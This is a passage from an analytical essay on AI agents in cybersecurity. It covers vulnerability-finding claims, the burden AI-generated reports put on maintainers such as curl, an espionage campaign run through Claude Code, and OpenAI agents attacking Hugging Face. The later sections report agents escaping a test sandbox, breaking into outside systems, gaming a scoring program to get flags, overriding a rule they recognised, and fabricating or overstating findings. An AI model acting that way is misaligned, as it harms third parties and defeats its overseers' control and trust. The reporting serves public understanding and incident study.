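It was reasonable to distrust Anthropic's claims in April, when nearly all the evidence was secret and came from the company selling the model. That distrust became harder to justify as Mozilla shipped its fixes and other projects published CVEs. The suspicion that the model wasn't ready also became less plausible in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Even if its claims were true, Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity.

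Newport's argument is about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. If older models could find many of the same flaws, agents were useful for this work before Mythos Preview.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, offers the best-known evidence that smaller models are enough. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained one of Anthropic's most prominent findings, a flaw that let outsiders take over a machine. All eight detected it. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model identified the full problem, while another rated the code robust. Newport cites the experiment twice, once from Fort and once from the head of Hugging Face, as though two groups had done it, and a reader corrected him in the comments.

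Fort had selected the right function out of millions of lines of code, so the models in this experiment didn't have to search for it. He also told them what the function did and which part of the data an outsider controlled. Giving a model such a fragment and asking it to assess the security is a strong hint that something is wrong. In a whole project, almost every fragment is harmless, and the model has to classify it as harmless nearly every time.

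Fort acknowledged that he hadn't tested whether the models could find vulnerabilities in a whole project. After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, he gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. They reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the experiment, concluded that the models were very poor at telling safe code from unsafe code. If they misjudged two-thirds of the time when given one fragment from each of FreeBSD's roughly 35,000 kernel files, they would raise about 23,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, since most code looks less suspicious than a newly repaired function, but it would still be far too many to check by hand.

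AISLE then tried a whole project. In *System Over Model*, Fort used a program that shows every file to a model, asks for possible flaws and then has the model recheck each one several times. On the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. After the flaw was fixed, they reported it in only 1 of 18 runs. The extra rounds of checking evidently removed many false alarms but also made the models miss the real flaw more often.

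Fort then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own checks. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from other AI tools, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. The computing for this work, a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws cost less than $100 in total.

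This answers much of the objection, because nobody told the model where to look. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real bugs, and the $100 excludes the time people spent reviewing them. clearbluejar, an outsider, repeated the method on about 50 files and reports in *System Over Model, Tested* that two open-weight models could find the known flaw, but that it was hard to pick out from the many false positives.

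Fort's program is also not an agent. It can search the code for text but can't run the code, so someone else has to prove that the flaws it reports are real. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, provide an input that demonstrates the flaw. Fort concedes that none of the small models came up with the hardest step of the FreeBSD exploit, though he didn't give them tools.

AISLE sells a more elaborate system that competes with Anthropic's, so it has an interest in showing that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. But by its own count, AISLE and Anthropic each had three FreeBSD security advisories in the spring of 2026. Sceptics are therefore probably right that defenders don't need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws, though a weaker model leaves more of the sorting and proving to other software or to people.

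### NOVA's 14,090 unnamed flaws

Help Net Security reports that NOVA, an automated system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. NOVA's own checks confirmed each one. Outsiders can hardly check the count, because Unit 42 has not named any of the projects, published CVE numbers or said when it reported any of the flaws to maintainers.

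The results may be very good. Only 8% of the findings are of kinds that fuzzers catch well. Most of the rest are faults such as missing permission checks, where the program keeps running normally but gives access to someone who shouldn't have it. XBOW and Mandiant both found such flaws hard to verify automatically, so independent checks matter more for them than for memory errors that crash the program.

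The only outside confirmation is that 85 findings (0.6%) match vulnerabilities in public records. Other people published most of these two to eight weeks after NOVA had found them, which is good evidence that those findings were real. These matches don't show how many of the other 14,005 findings are new flaws and how many are mistakes.

The findings are also unevenly spread. More than half come from fewer than 100 projects, which average over 70 findings each, while the other 3,800 or so projects average fewer than two. The number of serious flaws depends on which version of the standard severity scale is used. One version rates slightly more than a quarter of the findings high or critical, and a newer version rates nearly two fifths that way.

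Some of Anthropic's claims are also hard to check. Anthropic says that about 50 partners, most of them searching their own software, found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, accounts for 400 of these. Its staff considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give either rate.

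## What the reports cost the maintainers who receive them

By November 2026, Anthropic alone had sent more than 5,000 vulnerability reports to open-source projects, whose maintainers had to deal with them. The fullest record of that work comes from curl, a program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. He has written about AI-generated security reports since January 2024, at first complaining that they were false and now that there are too many true ones.

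### Reports of flaws that didn't exist

According to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, curl had received 415 reports by January 2024, a few years after it began paying bounties. Of these, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. Bad reports had always been easy to spot, but language models were starting to change that. One user, relying on Google's Bard, reported that the details of a coming security fix had leaked. Bard had made up the claim by combining details of old flaws. Another user described a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times and questioned the reporter, who replied with more made-up details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that more convincing bad reports are worse because they take longer to reject.

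In May 2025, someone reported a flaw in a function that curl doesn't have, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, then began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent what he called "AI slop". Stenberg wrote, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that the project had never received a valid report made with AI help.

Two months later, Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) counted about two reports a week, of which 20% were slop and only 5% described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on each report, and each of them spent 30 minutes to three hours on it. Some team members might have only three hours a week for curl.

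Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. The programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He blamed people as well as AI, since many reporters argued at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't help to fix it. Curl's experience in 2025 is a poor guide to the average project's, because reports to comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, stayed flat or fell slightly that year, according to HackerOne's figures. Stenberg couldn't fully explain the difference.

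### Reports of flaws that did

The reports changed in March 2026. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend in what he called an unscientific poll.

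In May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). By the end of the month, the average was more than one a day. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports, that he was worried about his team, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

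In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Curl had asked for them by joining OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking important open-source projects. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

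91% of the findings pointed to a real problem, close to the 94% of Anthropic's findings in general that outside firms had confirmed. But the maintainers judged only 11% to be vulnerabilities. Following the recommendation in the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which lowers the 11% somewhat, and with only 45 findings the difference from 15% could also be chance. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Most were problems no user had ever run into.

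By then, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty programme had produced in nearly seven years. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the 81 came from AI, but he wrote in October that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. AISLE, whose skilled staff check its AI tools' findings, accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year.

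Nearly all of these flaws were of low or medium severity. The exception, which a researcher at Anthropic found with OSS Scanner on 15 September, could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading data to it. An attack would more likely cause a crash, because running code this way requires many things to go right. Even so, it was the first flaw curl had rated high since October 2023, and the team brought the next release forward by two weeks. A project that ignored AI-generated reports to save time would have missed this flaw.

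### What triage costs per real flaw

If triaging each report takes 45 minutes and 5% of reports are valid, maintainers spend 15 hours on average reading 20 reports to find one real flaw. If half of the reports are valid, finding one takes 1.5 hours on average.

Curl spends more time on each report because several people look at it. At the low end of Stenberg's range, three people spend half an hour each. At that rate, finding one real flaw took 30 hours of triage in mid-2025 and about 10 hours in April 2026. By this measure, AI-assisted reports had become much more worthwhile.

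But the total work went up, because there were more reports and more of them were true. When a flaw is real, someone has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it all with the reporter. Suppose this takes ten hours per flaw, a figure chosen only for illustration. For every 100 reports, with no duplicates, the work is then:

| Valid rate | Triage per real flaw | Triage in total | Fixing and announcing | All work |
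|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 hours | 75 hours | 50 hours | 125 hours |
| 15% | 5 hours | 75 hours | 150 hours | 225 hours |
| 50% | 1.5 hours | 75 hours | 500 hours | 575 hours |

As the valid rate rises from 5% to 50%, triage per flaw falls by 90%, but the total work more than quadruples. The extra hours make the software safer, while hours spent on false reports are wasted, but a volunteer with three free hours a week has to fit both into that time. The table also leaves out ordinary bugs. About 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in 2026 turned out to describe such bugs, most of which also need fixing.

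A better model or a stricter check can reduce the number of false reports, but a project that receives more true reports than it has time for can only keep up by adding people or fixing flaws faster.

### Many people reporting the same flaw

Duplicates also arise because many people run the same few tools on the same code. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* adds that some of the reported flaws already had fixes.

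Suppose again that half of 100 reports are true. If each true report describes a different flaw, triage takes 1.5 hours per flaw. If five people report each flaw, the 50 true reports cover only ten flaws, and triage takes 7.5 hours per flaw. Maintainers can probably recognise a duplicate faster than they can assess a new flaw, but even at ten minutes per duplicate, triage still takes about 5.2 hours per flaw.

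Better models don't solve this problem. If every report were correct but ten people reported each flaw, triage at 45 minutes a report would again take 7.5 hours per flaw. Reporters can't easily avoid duplicates on a private list, because they can't see what others have sent.

The team behind OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it had gone from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. At 45 minutes each, the time needed rose from about 7 hours a month to 52. The article doesn't give separate counts of real flaws, duplicates and false reports, so it is unclear what would help OpenSSL most.

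### Who pays when a report is nearly free

Curl's bounties averaged about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. With a 5% chance of success, the average report was worth roughly $57 to its sender, so anyone who could produce reports for less would make money on average, even though 19 out of 20 were worthless to curl. An outside fund paid the bounties, but the maintainers lost time to the mistaken reports. A reporter whose finding proves wrong loses some reputation on HackerOne, but Stenberg pointed out that new users can open another account.

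This helps to explain why false reports are still a problem elsewhere. According to TechRadar, Google stopped accepting submissions to its bounty programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026, after a significant increase in invalid and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. Google plans to reassess the programme in early 2027. Stenberg wrote in the same month that slop had been practically gone from curl since spring. Google was still paying for reports and curl wasn't, which may account for some of the difference, though the reports also concern very different software.

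### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

Reporting a real vulnerability no longer takes much skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience describes finding one with two free AI models and six hours of work. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin for managing files and editing code, with more than 40,000 active installations. An attacker could use the flaw to make a logged-in administrator's browser submit changes the administrator didn't intend. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of Otto's report, and it received a CVE number.

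One success shows that a beginner can now do this, at least with this kind of software, but not how many beginners would succeed. If Otto had found nothing, CyberScoop might well not have run the story. The people who sent curl reports of imaginary flaws in 2025 also had little skill and used AI, and Stenberg thought many of them sincerely believed they were helping. But they had older models and had chosen a much harder target.

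Otto chose his target with advice from Google's Gemini, looking for software that people relied on but that experts had studied less closely than Linux. Plugins account for more than 90% of the vulnerabilities found in WordPress. He writes about security for a living and still needed six hours. He probably spent more time on his report than the person who checked it did, whereas the reverse was true of the slop sent to curl. Someone who lets an agent search overnight and forwards whatever it produces spends only a few minutes.

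Otto suspects that thousands of people are discovering they can do the same. If he is right, small plugins, which often have only one developer to read the reports, could soon have the same problem as curl.

### Ending payments and asking for proof

Reports to curl fell sharply after the bounties ended. But the project had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) acknowledges that the move could explain some of the fall. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without bounties, and was soon getting more reports than ever. By mid-March, no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, according to *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

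When someone on social media asked how curl had improved the quality of its reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Reports to other projects improved too, which supports him. Ending payments may have discouraged some people from sending rubbish, but it clearly didn't limit the number of valid reports.

Demanding proof also had little effect at first. Curl began questioning reporters who used AI in May 2025, but in July only about 5% of reports were valid. By late 2026, reports often came with a working demonstration of the problem. Producing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Demonstrations make it much easier to tell whether a problem exists, but they don't show that it matters. All 45 of Anthropic's findings came with one, yet 40 weren't vulnerabilities. Some demonstrated faults appear only when a program combines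 curl's options in a way that nobody is likely to use.

### Using agents to read the reports

Elastic, which makes search and security software, has its own agents do the first round of triage. Its bounty programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes each, the reports would have kept one engineer busy full-time for six months.

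Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* puts the cost of AI triage at about $2 a report. One agent assesses whether the flaw is real and who could realistically exploit it. A second agent assesses the report before seeing the first agent's conclusion, then looks for mistakes. The system rejects about 70% of reports at this stage. For some of the others, it tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine that shuts down after 30 minutes, and it succeeds about half the time. An engineer makes every final decision, partly because a report could contain hidden instructions to manipulate the agents.

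In a test on 764 old reports, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Elastic doesn't give the share of those reports that were valid. If it was 15%, as at curl, a program that rejected every report would also have agreed with the engineers 85% of the time. Elastic had also adjusted the system's rules using all of its more than 3,300 past reports, which presumably included the 764.

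On a smaller sample of 300 reports, 68% of those that the system accepted were valid, up from 52% before the adjustments. Wrongly accepting a report takes up some of an engineer's time, but wrongly rejecting one could leave a real flaw unfixed, and Elastic doesn't publish how often the system does this. The engineers may miss these wrong rejections if they get used to approving the system's decisions to reject. The system has been handling new reports for several weeks, and Elastic says it will publish the results when it has enough of them.

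For Elastic, $2 is clearly worth paying if the agents' summary saves even a few minutes of an engineer's time. The system would help less at curl, where most reports now describe a real problem and fixing these problems takes much of the maintainers' time. The system also depends on a long list of rules about which behaviour in Elastic's products is intentional, and a small project would have to write its own list.

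### Reports that come with a fix

A good patch saves maintainers work on true reports, which stricter checks can't do. In the pilot by Microsoft and GitHub, maintainers had fixed more than half of the reported flaws by mid-November. The curl project has had more mixed results with AI-written patches. Many of Anthropic's 45 findings came with a patch, and some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. About two weeks after the findings arrived by email, 11 of the reported bugs still needed attention.

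Stenberg is much happier with AISLE and has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with the company. Its staff have themselves contributed several dozen changes to curl's code, so AISLE's advantage may come less from its AI than from paying people to do some of the maintainers' work.

### Time off, openness and money

In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers rested and went back to work they enjoyed. When the month ended, Stenberg knew of no harm to users, though he said it was too early to be sure. Reports kept coming in large numbers after the break, and the 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as he had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). If Anthropic's researcher had found the serious upload flaw in July instead of September, the report might have had to wait.

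Since 26 October, people have had to report curl's low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Reporters can also check whether someone has already reported the same flaw, which should reduce duplicates. However, attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk only for less serious flaws. He has said that the maintainers are close to their limit.

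He would prefer companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Support continued for paying customers during the July break, which gave worried companies a good reason to sign a contract, but none did. Larger efforts have attracted more money. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five industry projects announced within about two months in mid-2026, including one backed by $5 billion from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. That project mainly serves corporate customers, while the Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to give maintainers a shared team for handling vulnerabilities. Another project, Chainguard's Athena, claimed to have processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, but the article doesn't report how many it had fixed.

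## Attacks on real organisations carried out by agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Unlike Stanford and the companies on HackerOne, these organisations had not given outsiders permission to attack their systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. Compared with laboratory tests, these cases are better evidence of what agents can do to an organisation that is trying to keep intruders out, but worse evidence of how often agents succeed, because nobody planned them as experiments and most of the information comes from the companies that made the models.

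### A spying campaign with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a cyber espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002, which it concluded was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means three to six, the group succeeded against 10% to 20% of its roughly 30 targets. Some news coverage made the campaign sound far more successful. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches of at least 30 organisations.

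A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems and looked for weaknesses. People decided whether to go ahead with an attack, whether to use stolen passwords to get further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours on getting into a system, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs and the longer reviews with the longer runs, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the working time. But they made the most important decisions in those few minutes, so their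 share of the time or effort is little evidence of how well the agent would have done without them.

The 80% to 90% figure also excludes the work of building the scaffold that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to do this and that it was "the hardest part of this entire system". Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed work that people did with other tools.

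Klein estimated that the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but said it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic". The group's working hours support this. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. A fully independent agent could have kept working overnight, so the group probably wanted someone there to check its work.

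Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says that the attackers had to validate every claimed result and that this is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An attacker can check a password quickly by trying it, but working out whether a stolen document is valuable takes longer.

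### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could verify. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He also said the techniques were all standard and detectable with existing tools. The Debrief's *Anthropic's first autonomous AI hack claim exposes the new front* notes that Anthropic left out the names of the targets, the full prompts and the records of what the agents did. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the whole thing "a marketing stunt".

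Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Some defenders could therefore use the evidence, which answers part of Beaumont's complaint, but the public still can't check Anthropic's claims.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for details that would show how useful the agent had been. She wanted to know which tasks it had sped up compared with ordinary software, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's report describes the group's tools as mostly standard open-source ones, so much of the campaign's speed may have come from automation that attackers had used for years.

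Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run a private one. She suspected they wanted to be seen. This is speculation about their motives, but if she is right, their choice of Claude is weak evidence that spies find such agents worth using.

No one seems to have independently corroborated Anthropic's account since. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group but appears to restate Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous". That wording fits Klein's description better than Anthropic's claim of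 an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

The basic story is plausible, because a company making up an advertisement would probably have left out the invented passwords and the fact that most targets seem to have resisted the attack. But the 80% to 90% figure is an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign shows an agent completing long stretches of an attack between human approvals, with few confirmed successes.

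### Hundreds of agents inside Hugging Face

Nobody approved the agents' actions in the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym's exploit-writing tasks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to agents running an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to Sol agents.

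OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had broken in, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports. The main dates, from both companies' accounts, are:

| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The attack begins |
| 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | They gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
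| 13 | Activity at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity |
| 20 | OpenAI links the activity to its own agents |
| 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly |

Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard they had already been cancelled.

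OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) puts the exact number that communicated at 1,196, out of "tens of thousands" of runs in that period. Even if there were just 20,000 runs, only about 6% of the agents exchanged messages and 3.5% took part in the attack.

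Many of the 700 agents also relied on a method that another agent had found. METR describes one agent that worked out how to get files from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using its method within hours. A group of 1,200 agents that share what they find would have about a 95% chance of getting in even if each agent had an independent chance of only 0.25%. The attack is therefore strong evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but it tells us little about what any one of them could do alone.

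The attack was still remarkable for software that nobody was directing. The agents used vulnerabilities that the systems' makers didn't know about, ran commands on dozens of servers and copied some private data. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face also had a security team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login details, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models and data it offers to the public.

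### Noise, detection and cost

The agents were persistent but inefficient. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* puts the campaign at about 108 hours, and Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. The agents were careful with destructive commands on Hugging Face's cloud systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, said they always ran them in a mode that only simulates the result.

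Nathan Hamiel, who directs research at Kudelski Security, argued in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) that defenders can use this noise to catch such attacks quickly. Hugging Face caught this one with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. But the company said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been running commands on its servers for a day or two, over a weekend, before it noticed. They had gained administrator-level access by then.

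AI agents also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. They went through the records in hours, work that the company estimates would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the job because the records were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the agents' records. They found agents unreliable at this kind of investigation but considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They didn't notice Sol lying about its findings, but they weren't confident they would have detected it.

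OpenAI has not disclosed the cost of the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" (computing power for running them) to get onto the internet. In August, it added that the agents most responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task in the earlier ExploitGym study. As a very rough comparison, 1,200 agents would cost about $42,000 at that rate. The true figure was probably much higher, because some of OpenAI's agents worked for days and had budgets far beyond those of its public products. Hamiel assumed that the cost was "astronomical" and pointed out that attackers have budgets too. Without a figure from OpenAI, we can't tell from this attack whether a criminal would find agents good value.

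### Was it marketing?

When OpenAI admitted responsibility, many people suspected a stunt. One social media user told the journalist Casey Newton that the story was "basically a marketing pitch" by a company that depends on investors. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called this "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had broken into a partner company, and hadn't noticed for days. He found it more plausible that OpenAI might present a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the harm of seeming unable to control them.

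Hamiel's criticism, written two days after OpenAI's admission, was more careful. He accepted that AI was making real progress in offensive security and said he wasn't claiming the incident was a stunt. But he thought OpenAI's statement read more like marketing than an incident report. He wanted to know how the models had found a zero-day, what the test environment looked like and how much it had cost.

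The order of events is evidence against a stunt. Five days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, without knowing whose models were involved. An outside threat intelligence firm, writing in SC Media, also says it retrieved 510 files that the agents had left in public places on Hugging Face, including their tools and stolen data. The firm has its own services to sell, but the files support the companies' account for the period they cover, which is less than nine hours of the attack.

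The reports of 26 August make it very hard to argue that the attack was staged. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent getting onto the internet against the rules as early as May, and that it should have acted on such signs sooner. METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. The two groups weren't completely independent, since OpenAI supplied the records and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. But they corrected OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers.

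The reports also supplied much of the detail that Hamiel had found missing, including the sequence of events, the types of flaw and the models' reasoning. They confirmed that the agents were noisy and had trouble staying within their task, but didn't answer his question about cost. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording contributed to the agents' behaviour.

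### Attacking the wrong organisation

Hundreds of agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI this did not improve their scores. METR and Redwood found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden flag for any task without solving it as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it in case it also checked how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make this check.

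An agent that causes as much trouble during a test as OpenAI's agents did is a poor tool, however capable it is. A human penetration tester who broke into the wrong company could lose the client and face prosecution. The agents also damaged OpenAI itself. Their activity knocked out one of its internal services on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, they returned to OpenAI's networks and gained full administrator access to a group of research machines. OpenAI then quarantined the model and delayed training of newer ones, which it says significantly set back its research.

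The agents rarely gave up, which accounts for both their ability and their failure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents need to try again after errors to finish long tasks, but when a task has no permitted solution, the same persistence can lead them to look for one that isn't permitted.

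Interviewed in Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Gary Marcus agreed that AI systems were becoming more powerful, since developers now make them repeat a task until they get it right. But he called them "fundamentally not actually that smart", because telling them not to steal passwords doesn't ensure that they understand what this means. The records only partly support him, because one agent evidently recognised the rule it went on to break. It wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

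Other agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. Those that took part also interfered with one another. One complained that another group's programs were blocking its work and that the group had ignored its requests to pause. This variation in behaviour resembles the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured on harmless tasks, but the stakes here were much higher.

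OpenAI's customers face a smaller risk than these results suggest. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could be more than 100 times lower when they ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. This is the company's own measurement, and a hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. If 3% of runs went wrong without these protections, 30 in every 100,000 would still go wrong with them.

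Anthropic and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's, Brangham and Norris report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, a group that normally includes Google.

GTG-1002 avoided this problem by having a person approve each major step, which took only minutes for every few hours of Claude's work. But the review time grows with the number of agents. If each agent needs a five-minute review for every two hours it works, supervising 1,200 agents that run continuously would require 50 people on duty at all times.

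## The same question in programming, freelance and office work

An exploit either opens a system or doesn't, but most work has no such test. Somebody has to judge whether a program is worth releasing, whether a client would pay for a drawing, or whether a shop is well run. Programming can be tested only in part, because automatic tests catch many mistakes in code but can't show that anybody needs it.

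### Slower developers who felt faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%.

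The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, months before the models that changed Karpathy's mind. They also knew their projects very well, which probably left less for AI to contribute. But their misjudgement still matters, because much of what people report about agents comes from users estimating their own speed.

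### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

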